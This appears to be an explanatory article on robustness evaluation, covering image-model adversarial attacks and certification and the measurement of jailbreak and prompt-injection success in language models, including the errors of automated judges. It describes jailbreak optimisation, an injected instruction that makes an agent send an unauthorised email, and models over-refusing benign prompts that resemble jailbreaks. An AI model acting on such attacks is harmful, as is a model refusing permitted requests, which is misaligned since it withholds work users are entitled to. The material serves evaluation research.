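Often it does. For many shifts between image datasets, plotting different models' accuracy before the shift against their accuracy after it gives nearly a straight line, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". *Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes how engineers fit a line to models tested on both datasets, check the fit with $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the line explains), and use the line to predict a new model's accuracy after the shift.

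Worst-group accuracy may not follow such a line. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examined data from several sources in which the relationship between source and label changes. Across five training runs with different random seeds, worst-group accuracy before the shift was not strongly correlated with worst-group accuracy after it. The size of the shift was a much better predictor. But five runs of the same method probably differ little before the shift, which makes a correlation harder to detect than it would be across many different models.

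A model's loss on one dataset can predict its loss on another. For language models, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs on the Line* that the pretraining data determine the relationship between the two losses, while model size, architecture and optimiser settings generally have little influence. A trend fitted to models pretrained on one dataset may therefore give poor predictions for models pretrained on another.

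Even a loss measured directly on shifted data can be a poor guide to accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) compares checkpoints of one model by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average cross-entropy. On data like the training data, perplexity fell as the F1 score (a measure of correct predictions) rose, with a correlation of −0.94. On shifted data, the checkpoint with the highest accuracy had one of the worst perplexities.

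The paper links this reversal to growing confidence. Suppose that an early checkpoint has margins of 0.5 when right and −0.5 when wrong, while a late one has margins of 4 and −4. In this two-class example, the accuracies are invented:

| Checkpoint | Accuracy before shift | Cross-entropy before shift | Accuracy after shift | Cross-entropy after shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 0.57 | 55% | 0.70 |
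| Late | 95% | 0.22 | 60% | 1.62 |

The late checkpoint is more accurate on both datasets, but after the shift its confident errors more than double the loss.

When the shifted data have no labels, engineers can't measure loss or accuracy on them, but they can check how often several models agree. In *ODP-Bench* (2025), the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.926 on ImageNet-R, a shifted version of ImageNet, and 0.979 on RxRx1, a set of cell images. The models' probabilities, by contrast, were a poor guide to their accuracy on both datasets.

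## Do robustness tests of language models have the same problem?

Yes, and they have a source of error that image tests lack. A tester can confirm that an attack on an image classifier succeeded by comparing the predicted class with the label. Testers of language models usually rely on another language model, called a judge, to assess whether a reply is harmful or wrong. The judge can miss failures, which makes the tested model look more robust than it is, or flag harmless replies, which makes it look less robust.

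### The target and its missing formula

The tester wants to know how likely a deployed model is to give a harmful or wrong answer under a defined kind of pressure. The pressure might come from a user who keeps insisting on a false claim, or from a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define an attack success probability for jailbreaks. In its simplest form it is

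$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{P\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,s(L(\tau(P)),\,P) = 1\,\big],$$

where $P$ is a harmful request from a population $\mathcal{D}$, $\tau$ turns it into an attack, $L$ is the model with all its settings, and $s$ is 1 if the reply counts as a failure. Researchers have not agreed on what to put into this formula.

They disagree most about $s$. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) could not reproduce the published success rates of some attacks in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, partly because studies define success differently. Some count an attack as successful if the model avoids an explicit refusal, while others require a substantive attempt at an answer or a reply that fulfils the harmful purpose. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* why nothing as simple as the 0-1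 loss is available. Replies can have any length, people disagree about what is harmful, many replies fall between refusal and compliance, and no standard distance between texts captures a difference in meaning.

A test's result also depends on which requests it uses. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 requests that were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model that answers requests that don't clearly violate the policy may be behaving as intended.

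The limits on the attacker are also unclear. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, point out that image testers restrict pixel changes because a large enough change alters the correct answer. A dangerous reply is dangerous whatever the prompt looks like, so researchers almost always leave the prompt unrestricted. Their position paper has no experiments, but uses six case studies to argue that security problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older image problems.

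Finally, the number of attempts changes what a success rate measures. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 independent attempts is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published comparison gave one attack 392 replies per request and its rival one, then reported success rates of 89% and 31%. They also sent unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In the study that supplied the requests, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

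### Training on likelihood or reward

The probability a language model assigns to a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), each conditional on the tokens before it. Training on example replies lowers the average cross-entropy per token, so a token that decides whether the model refuses has the same weight in the loss as any other.

Suppose the correct reply to a dangerous request is a 200-token refusal, and the first token determines whether the model refuses. Model 1 gives that token a probability of 0.99 and model 2 gives it 0.5. This difference raises model 2's average loss per token by only 0.0034 relative to model 1's. If model 2's loss is 0.01 lower on each of the other 199 tokens, it has the lower average loss, even though it complies 50% of the time and model 1 complies 1% of the time.

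Developers usually then train the model to produce replies that score highly under a reward model, which is trained to predict people's preferences. Even if every score is accurate, high scores on most prompts can outweigh the low score of a rare harmful reply in the average, just as large margins can offset errors in image tests.

When developers train a system against known attacks, Maple and colleagues note, they may teach it to recognise the style of a jailbreak and reject any prompt that resembles one, even when the request is benign. In their benchmark of eight open-weight systems, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% under attack, but it fell for three of the five larger systems. Refusals triggered by style could explain the fall, but so could genuine robustness, failure to understand the altered prompts, or errors by the judge.

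### What an automated attack optimises

An automated attack needs a quantity to optimise, but no formula measures how harmful a reply is. According to Rando and colleagues, researchers have therefore used proxies such as the probability that the model begins its reply with a fixed phrase of agreement. Raising this probability again involves cross-entropy, but here the attack lowers it, because the target is a reply that the attacker wants.

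A model can begin agreeably and then say nothing harmful, or give a harmful answer that begins differently. Suppose one prompt produces the fixed opening 60% of the time, but only 5% of those replies are harmful and none of the others are. Another prompt produces the opening only 1% of the time, but 20% of all its replies are harmful. The attack selects the first prompt because the opening is more likely, even though that prompt produces harm only 3% of the time, compared with 20% for the second. This error corresponds to E2 in image tests, the error from optimising the wrong loss.

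The search is also weaker than in image tests, so E3 is probably larger. Text consists of discrete tokens, so an attack can't move it a small step along a gradient. Rando and colleagues describe the available methods as close to random search and say that human experts still find stronger attacks. Schwinn and colleagues add that automated attacks often have success rates well below 100%, even on undefended models. In image tests, an attacker who can change the image without limit should always succeed, so a failure reveals a faulty test. Language model tests lack this check, because a failed unrestricted attack may only mean that the search was poor.

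*A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 audit of automated judges, gives some evidence on whether optimisation increases harm. It reports that people's harm ratings stayed largely flat while several attacks ran. But the raters saw only replies that an automated judge had already flagged. Their ratings would also stay flat if an attack produced many more flagged replies and the same share of them were harmful.

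### How a judge can reverse a ranking

Suppose that 5% of model A's replies under attack are harmful, compared with 10% of model B's. The judge catches 90% of A's harmful replies but only 30% of B's, perhaps because B surrounds them with warnings. It also flags 8% of the harmless replies from either model. For 1,000 replies from each model, the results are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 50 | 100 |
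| Harmful replies flagged | 45 | 30 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 76 | 72 |
| Total flagged | 121 | 102 |
| Measured harmful rate | 12.1% | 10.2% |

B looks safer but gives harmful replies twice as often. Its measured rate is almost exactly right, but only because the 70 harmful replies the judge missed nearly cancel the 72 false alarms.

If $t$ is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, $f$ its false-alarm rate and $m$ the measured rate, then on average

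$$m = t\alpha + f(1-\alpha), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha = \frac{m - f}{t - f}.$$

The second equation is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. For model A it gives $(0.121-0.08)/(0.90-0.08) = 5\%$, and for model B $(0.102-0.08)/(0.30-0.08) = 10\%$. The estimator requires $t$ to be higher than $f$, and its estimates become unstable when the two are close, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains.

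The tester needs a separate catch rate for each model. Using the average of 60% for both would give 7.9% for A and 4.2% for B, which is still the wrong order. A correction with shared error rates cannot change the order, because a higher measured rate gives a higher corrected rate.

For the same reason, a judge that makes the same errors on every model ranks them correctly, apart from sampling noise. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) describes 1,000 simulations in which randomly flipping judgements barely changed the ranking of models, with mean rank correlations of 0.933 to 0.975. As the paper acknowledges, this doesn't rule out systematic bias, which is what reverses the order of A and B.

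A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still misstate how they compare. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which half of each system's replies are harmful and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates of harmful replies are 46% and 60%. The judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, while for the second system it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models.

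Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If an attack counts as successful when the judge flags any of ten replies, and the judge wrongly flags 8% of harmless replies, then ten harmless replies have a 57% chance of being recorded as a success, assuming independent errors. An attack can therefore score well by producing many replies, even if none of them is harmful.

### How large are judges' errors?

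The evidence for this effect in *A Coin Flip for Safety* comes from 6,642 replies that people rated on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more counted as harmful. The replies came from four open-weight models under five attacks, including plain repeated requests. An automated judge had flagged every one of them, but the raters found only 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper gives the right counts but swaps the percentages.)

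The researchers then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, where guessing would be right half the time. On average the judges did only slightly better. One judge was right 45% of the time on replies by a Llama model to plain requests and 58% on replies by a larger Gemma model to the same kind of request. Changing the threshold for flagging a reply didn't solve the problem. Adding judges didn't reliably help either, because for some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

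The "coin flip" accuracy applies to these selected replies and would be misleading for a whole test, because most replies to attacks are plain refusals or irrelevant text, which are easier to judge. The selection removed those that the first judge recognised as safe. But the flagged replies determine the reported success rate. When the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of flagged replies that were truly harmful, the attack that had seemed best in one comparison became the worst.

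That adjustment removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful replies that the judge missed. In the example of models A and B, it would give 4.5% and 3.0%, so B would still look safer. The audit couldn't measure how much harm its first judge missed, because nobody labelled the unflagged replies.

In other tests, the judges' main error is missing harm. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two researchers labelled 200 replies without seeing the judge's labels. The judge's labels differed from theirs on 14 replies, 13 of which were harmful replies it had labelled safe. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, found that three judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies, in one case by a ratio of about 20 to 1. Another judge erred in the opposite direction, so no general adjustment, up or down, could correct all of these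 errors.

Superficial features can also sway a judge. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested the effect of adding only an apology to a reply, which shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety*. Changing the judge's instructions may not help much. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found them unlikely to change their verdicts when the tester's definition of safety differed from the one they had learned.

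Judges do better on some tasks. *PersistBench* (2026) measures two failures linked to a model's long-term memory of its user: bringing up remembered information where it doesn't belong, and sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. Models that the judge gave higher failure rates also tended to rank lower in human comparisons, with correlations of −0.90 and −0.88. The replies were not attack outputs that another judge had already flagged, which may partly explain the contrast with the audit.

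### When the correction fails

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) estimates the judge's error rates from a calibration set, a sample of replies that people have also labelled. In simulations with 200 calibration replies and 1,000 test replies, 95% confidence intervals for the corrected rate contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the uncorrected rate almost never did.

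The method assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the calibration and test replies. The share of harmful replies can differ between the two sets, but a judge that catches 90% of the harmful replies in one must catch 90% in the other. Evidence that error rates vary with the model and the attack is therefore a reason not to reuse one calibration set for every test.

Measured against human labels, Maple and colleagues' group of judges missed 16.4% of unsafe replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those error rates held across the whole benchmark, the judges would flag at least 37.9% of replies from any system, even one that was always safe. The benchmark's measured rates are 11.08% and 18.65%, so the correction would give negative rates. The labelled replies were presumably harder to judge than typical ones.

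A measured failure rate of zero is also hard to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies agents that handle customer transactions and a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. It argues that when such a judge reports no failures, nobody can put a limit on the true rate without human labels. That claim is too strong if the judge's catch rate is known. If the judge catches 20% of failures and flags none in 1,000 independent replies, the true failure rate is probably below 1.5%. But the argument holds if the agents may be failing in ways that the judge never catches.

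### When to rely on human labels

Correcting a weak judge can take more human labels than measuring the harmful rate directly. Suppose that people label a random 200 replies from each model in the earlier example, and that the judge labels an unlimited number. The formula of Lee and colleagues gives these approximate 95% margins of error:

| | Model A (true rate 5%) | Model B (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|
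| Corrected judge | ±4.6 points | ±19 points |
| Human labels alone | ±3.0 points | ±4.2 points |

The tester should ignore the judge here, particularly for B, because the judge adds more uncertainty than the extra replies it labels remove. About 430 human labels per model would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5% and 10%.

A good judge can reverse this advantage, but rare failures make that harder. Under Lee and colleagues' criterion, a judge that is right on 95% of both harmful and harmless replies beats human labels alone only when the true rate of harmful replies is between about 6% and 94%. A well-defended model's rate may be far below 6%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of replies, met the criterion, though one did on another benchmark. Both benchmarks concern general preferences.

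Prediction-powered inference starts with the failure rate among the human-labelled replies and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's flag rates on the test and labelled sets. A version called PPI++ chooses the fraction to reduce the variance, so a useless judge has little influence on the estimate. Lee and colleagues show that this type of estimate becomes biased when the true failure rate differs between the labelled and test sets. Labelling a random sample of the test replies avoids this bias.

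Human labels contain errors as well. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reviewers who saw neither verdict re-examined 84 replies on which the judge and the original human labels disagreed. They agreed with the judge on 18, including 16 of the 74 supposed misses. Because they re-examined only disagreements, their review could only lower the judge's apparent error rate, and it didn't correct cases where the judge and the first labeller were both wrong. Rando and colleagues add that non-experts struggle to tell whether dangerous technical instructions would work, so some replies need a specialist.

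### Checking the outcome directly

A tester can sometimes do without a judge. For a question with a known answer, a program can check whether the model still answers correctly under pressure. Rando and colleagues discuss a similar check for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. If the hidden instruction is to send an unauthorised email, the tester can check whether the agent sent it. With a reliable check, every attack recorded as successful did succeed, so a failed search can again only overstate the agent's robustness. However, such tests rely on simulated environments, new tasks take a lot of work to build, and many harmful replies have no outcome to check.

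Schwinn and colleagues propose artificial targets that are easier to measure. A developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input, then see whether an attack can extract the key. The tester doesn't need a judge to decide whether the attack succeeded, and knows in advance that a successful input exists. Any failure is therefore a failure of the search, so the failure rate measures E3 directly, which image tests on ordinary models can't do.

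Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that progress on artificial targets may not carry over to real attacks. People have broken most leading models with simple rewordings that automated attacks had not found. Rando and colleagues also favour smaller, well-defined problems for scientific work, but they think demonstrating a serious real-world weakness is valuable even when nobody can quantify the harm precisely.

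## How can robustness be measured without trusting one surrogate?

Attacks can set an upper limit on robust accuracy, and proofs can set a lower one. An error that an attack finds is real, whichever loss guided the search. A proof, called a certificate, shows that no permitted change to an image alters the model's prediction, so it holds even if every attack was badly designed.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 images. Attacks break 440 of them, including any that the model misclassifies without an attack. A verifier, a program that tries to construct certificates, proves that the model classifies another 400 correctly under every permitted change. Robust accuracy on these images is therefore between 40% and 56%. The other 160 are undecided, because the attacks may have missed an error or the verifier may have missed a proof. Better attacks can lower the upper limit, and a better verifier can raise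 the lower one. Sampling error widens the range to about 37–59% for the population that the images came from.

The range can be much narrower. Croce and Hein attacked an MNIST network that Zhang and others had trained to be easy to certify against pixel changes of up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The network's robust accuracy was proven to be at least 93.32%. The attacks in the original paper had left its accuracy at 96.38%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 93.96%. Weak attacks therefore accounted for most of the original three-point gap, and only about 64 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided.

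### AutoAttack's four attacks

AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein fixed all the settings in advance, so nobody has to tune them for each new defence. The last column of the table gives each attack's largest gap to the best single attack on the same model, across the models in their main comparison.

| Attack | What it optimises | Search per image | Failure it covers | Largest shortfall |
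|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | Cross-entropy | One run of 100 steps | A badly chosen step size | 89.5 points |
| Targeted APGD | Targeted DLR | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes | Saturated cross-entropy, or a maximum in the wrong place | 11.9 points |
| Targeted FAB | Distance to the nearest error | 100 steps for each of nine wrong classes | Reliance on climbing a loss | 58.8 points |
| Square Attack | Margin loss, without gradients | 5,000 runs of the model | Masked gradients | 70.9 points |

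APGD begins with steps twice as large as the permitted change and checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it resumes from the best input so far. This schedule lets it explore the threat set with large steps before refining the result with smaller ones.

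The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 models, PGD with cross-entropy loss and the fixed step size that most often worked best reduced average accuracy to 54.84%. APGD with the same loss reduced it to 54.00%, and switching APGD to the DLR loss reduced it to 48.53%.

FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error. At each step, it treats the boundary between the correct class and a chosen wrong class as flat and moves towards the nearest point on it. The attack succeeds if the final change is within the permitted limit. Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and keeps each change that improves the loss.

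Each attack does badly on at least one model. One network classified 89.48% of images correctly after the cross-entropy attack and none after the DLR attack. FAB caused no new errors on another network, whose k-winners-take-all layers keep only the largest activations and make the loss surface very jagged. Its accuracy stayed at 79.28%, the same as on unaltered images. Targeted DLR reduced that network's accuracy to 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, because they succeeded on partly different images.

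### What large re-tests found

Published robustness scores have often been too high. According to Talluri, Athalye and others in 2018 at least partly defeated seven defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Those defences had masked their gradients. The problem continued after Carlini and others published guidelines for testing defences in 2019. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) cites re-tests by Tramèr and others of 13 later defences, all of which were less robust than first reported.

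In 2020, Croce and Hein ran a larger audit, using AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 models with no random component, 48 had lower accuracy than their papers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. Talluri wrongly says that it exceeded 10 points in most cases. Among the 46 models in the main results, the median drop was about four points.

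The exception was a network whose developers had attacked it with 200 steps from each of 180 random starts. They reported 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. A thorough conventional search can therefore match AutoAttack, but it takes much more computation. Not every drop reflects a stronger attack, since some papers had tested only a subset of the images.

The cross-entropy attack alone beat the published result for 21 of the 49 models, while targeted DLR did so for 45. Part of this difference comes from search effort, because the targeted attack runs nine times. Cross-entropy did better on randomised defences, where it was the strongest single attack in all nine tests. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step in three of these tests, but not in the other six, where the randomness had little influence. AutoAttack lowered the published score in all nine tests, by more than 10 points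 in seven of them.

### RobustBench in 2025 and 2026

*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a leaderboard that combines a standard AutoAttack test with attacks that outside researchers design for particular models. Anyone can also submit a better attack for inclusion. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the leaderboard lists each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that anyone has found. When the two differ, the lowest accuracy found is the better upper limit on the model's true accuracy under attack.

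*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls AutoAttack the most reliable robustness evaluation to date, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as RobustBench's standard tool. These statements come from users of AutoAttack, not from new tests of it. According to Bunzel, the 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 track date from 2018 to 2024, so the track provides little evidence about newer defences.

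Talluri reports that Margin Decomposition, the attack that handles the two terms of the margin loss separately, found more errors than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. This is compatible with Croce and Hein's 2020 proposal of AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

RobustBench also restricts which models can enter. It excludes classifiers with zero gradients, for example, because standard attacks are unreliable on them. A high AutoAttack score is weaker evidence of robustness for a defence that breaks such a rule than for an ordinary adversarially trained network.

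### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs for a particular defence, using full knowledge of how that defence works. The tester looks for whatever would stop a standard attack and changes the loss or the search to get around it.

Uesato and colleagues give a clear example. A defence used PixelCNN, a model that estimates how probable an image is, to reject improbable images as suspicious. With a threshold that rejected 1% of ordinary images, it caught 99.7% of the images that a standard PGD attack had altered. Uesato and colleagues then added a term to the attack's loss:

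$$J(x) + \lambda\,\big(-\ln p(x)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the margin, which is negative when the classifier is wrong, $p(x)$ is the probability PixelCNN assigns to the image, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Minimising the sum produced images that fooled the classifier and had a higher probability under PixelCNN than the originals. The detector flagged none of them at the same threshold.

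When a component such as JPEG compression blocks the gradient, a tester can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA runs the real component to compute the prediction, but computes the gradient as if the component returned its input unchanged. Compression alters an image only slightly, so this approximate gradient usually points in a useful direction. For a randomised component, the tester can again average the gradient over many random settings.

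Designing such an attack takes skill, and a failed attack does not by itself prove that the model is robust. The tester may have misunderstood the defence, or the defence's developers may have tried less hard to break it than an outsider would.

### Checking whether the attack failed

Pintor and colleagues developed six indicators that a program can compute while an attack runs. They can reveal that an attack was too faulty to measure robustness, but they don't measure robustness themselves.

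| Indicator | Warning sign | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by at least 10% on average at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 | Average the loss over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack passes through an error but returns a correctly classified image | Return the best input found |
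| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the defended model | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the changes | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues discovered silent success in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries.

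They tried the indicators on seven defences, most of which had original tests already known to be wrong. They repaired each attack according to the indicators that had triggered and measured accuracy on 100 images:

| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
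| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength" | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

At least one indicator triggered for every original attack. None triggered in two control tests, one on an undefended network with 0% accuracy under attack and the other on an adversarially trained network with 48%.

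No single loss was reliable on every defence. Cross-entropy failed completely on defensive distillation, which saturates the softmax. DLR avoided that problem but did poorly on deep neural rejection, where the logits tend to be almost equal for images unlike the training data. This makes DLR's denominator extremely small, so the loss saturates too. A tester who used only DLR because of its record in the 2020 audit would have overstated the robust accuracy of deep neural rejection by at least 18 points.

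Pintor and colleagues also applied APGD to six recently published models, five of which came from RobustBench or had comparable standing. The unconstrained attack failed on two to five of ten images for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. They conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable, which seems too strong for the five models where the attack failed on only some images. An unconstrained attack can get stuck in a flat region far from the original image, which needn't affect a search within 8/255. They also ran only the two APGD attacks, without FAB or Square Attack. The result justifies trying other losses on these models, but it doesn't show that their published scores are wrong.

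A gradient-free search is a simpler check. If Square Attack or SPSA finds more errors than the gradient attacks, the gradients are probably misleading. RobustBench flags a model when this happens. The main results of the 2020 audit include 28 CIFAR-10 models tested with pixel changes of about 8/255, and Square Attack was the strongest single attack on only one of them, the k-winners-take-all network. On MNIST, however, it matched or beat the gradient attacks on all nine networks, with a lead of up to 5.6 points. A flag is therefore a reason to search further, but it doesn't prove that a defence is broken.

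The opposite result is less informative, because gradient-free search is inefficient. On one CIFAR-10 model, Square Attack left accuracy at 71.43%, whereas an attack using the targeted DLR loss reduced it to 0.53%.

Plotting the loss during an attack can show whether the search has converged, but it can't replace counting the model's errors. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and recorded 20-step PGD attacks on 3,000 images per network. Adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies had average loss curves that looked similar, and the number of steps before the first error distinguished them better.

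### Three ways to certify an image

Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates a range for every unit in the network. Suppose that each input $x_i$ of a linear unit lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. The unit's output $b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ is then at most

$$b + \sum_{w_i > 0} w_i u_i + \sum_{w_i < 0} w_i l_i,$$

and swapping $l_i$ and $u_i$ gives the lower limit. A ReLU unit replaces negative values with zero, so the program does the same to both ends of its range. It works through the network layer by layer, and certifies the image if the correct logit minus each wrong logit has a lower limit above zero.

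The calculation takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice, but the ranges can be too wide. Suppose an attacker can move a single pixel $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6, and the model has two hidden units, $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, and a margin of $a - b - 0.3$. The true margin is $x - 0.3$, which never falls below 0.1, so the model is robust. IBP's bounds are $a \geq 0.8$ and $b \leq 0.6$, which give a lower bound of −0.1 on the margin. It fails to certify the image because it combines the value of $a$ at $x = 0.4$ with the value of $b$ at $x = 0.6$.

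Methods such as CROWN and DeepZ avoid this error by expressing the limits on each unit as linear functions of the layer before and tracing them back to the pixels. In this example, they would reduce $a - b$ to $x$. These methods can handle networks as large as ResNet-34, according to *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021), but they take more time and memory than IBP. They are still inexact when a ReLU unit's input can be either positive or negative, because straight lines can only approximate the ReLU's bend.

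Complete verification removes the approximation. Given enough time, it either finds a permitted change that causes an error or proves that there is none. A solver can do this by treating each uncertain ReLU unit as on and then as off, which leaves a linear problem for each combination of settings. Fifty uncertain units give up to $2^{50}$ combinations, or about a million billion. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but Jovanović and colleagues still describe these approaches as requiring too much computation to be practical. If the solver runs out of time, the image stays undecided.

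Complete verification can also test the attacks used on small networks. Uesato and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others in which PGD came close to the best possible attack on such networks. But the proofs depend on correct software. Talluri mentions a benchmark, SoundnessBench, that exposed bugs in three established verifiers, so a reported certificate can occasionally be false.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and others established as a certification method in 2019, works for much larger networks because it needs only their predictions. It replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one, which adds random noise to many copies of the image and returns the most common prediction. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the most common class has a probability of at least $p > \tfrac12$, the smoothed prediction cannot change within a distance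 of

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The tester has to estimate $p$ by sampling, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the model makes the same prediction for all 1,000 noisy copies, $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a certified distance of 0.62. If it makes the same prediction for all of 100,000 copies, the distance increases only to 0.95.

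This distance limits the total change across the image. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74, so neither certificate covers the usual threat set. More noise can extend the certified distance but makes images harder to classify. Once deployed, the smoothed model also needs many runs for each prediction, which Jovanović and colleagues say makes it unsuitable for some applications.

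### When tighter bounds train worse models

Verifiers usually certify few images for a network with standard training, and Jovanović and colleagues found the same after adversarial training. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is therefore probably wide for most models on the RobustBench leaderboard, even when the attacks are strong.

Certified training tries to narrow this range by making the network easier to verify. It computes cross-entropy from the worst logits the bounds allow, using the lowest value for the correct class and the highest for every other class. Unlike a PGD estimate, this loss can't be lower than the true worst-case cross-entropy, so its average divided by $\ln 2$ is an upper limit on the adversarial error, although often a loose one.

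Jovanović and colleagues found that training with tighter bounds produced worse models, even though tighter bounds bring the training loss closer to the true worst case. They trained networks with five kinds of bounds and certified each network with the bounds used to train it. The tightness score in the table measures how well the bounds certify an ordinary MNIST network, and higher values mean tighter bounds. The permitted pixel change was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

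| Bounds | Tightness | Continuous loss? | Low sensitivity? | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% | Out of memory |

IBP, the loosest method, gave the best result on both datasets. Across four datasets and several networks, no tighter method consistently beat it, though CROWN-IBP (R) did slightly better in one case.

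The problem must lie in the training. Jovanović and colleagues proved that, with a perfect optimiser, strictly tighter bounds can never lower certified accuracy. The hBox bounds are strictly tighter than IBP's, so better weights exist for hBox than the ones gradient descent found. Jovanović and colleagues attribute the problem to two properties of the loss.

One is discontinuity. In their example, an input $x$ between −1 and 1 passes through a unit to give the output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$. For any weight $w$ between −1 and 1, the lowest possible output is 1, which is also the bound IBP gives. CROWN uses one of two straight lines as its lower limit for the ReLU. When $w$ is zero or slightly negative, it uses the flat line and gives the correct bound of 1. When $w$ is slightly positive, it uses the sloping line and gives a bound of $w$, just above zero. The bound therefore drops from 1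 to almost 0 as $w$ rises past zero, and the gradient before the drop does not indicate it.

The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If gradient descent moves the first layer's weights along a straight line, the IBP bound is piecewise linear. The DeepZ and CROWN bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree can reach $2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1}$, where $M$ is the number of units per layer and $B$ grows with depth. For a network with two hidden layers and 100 units in every layer, $B$ is 1 and the limit is 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. The formula gives only the highest possible degree, so it doesn't measure how irregular the loss is in practice.

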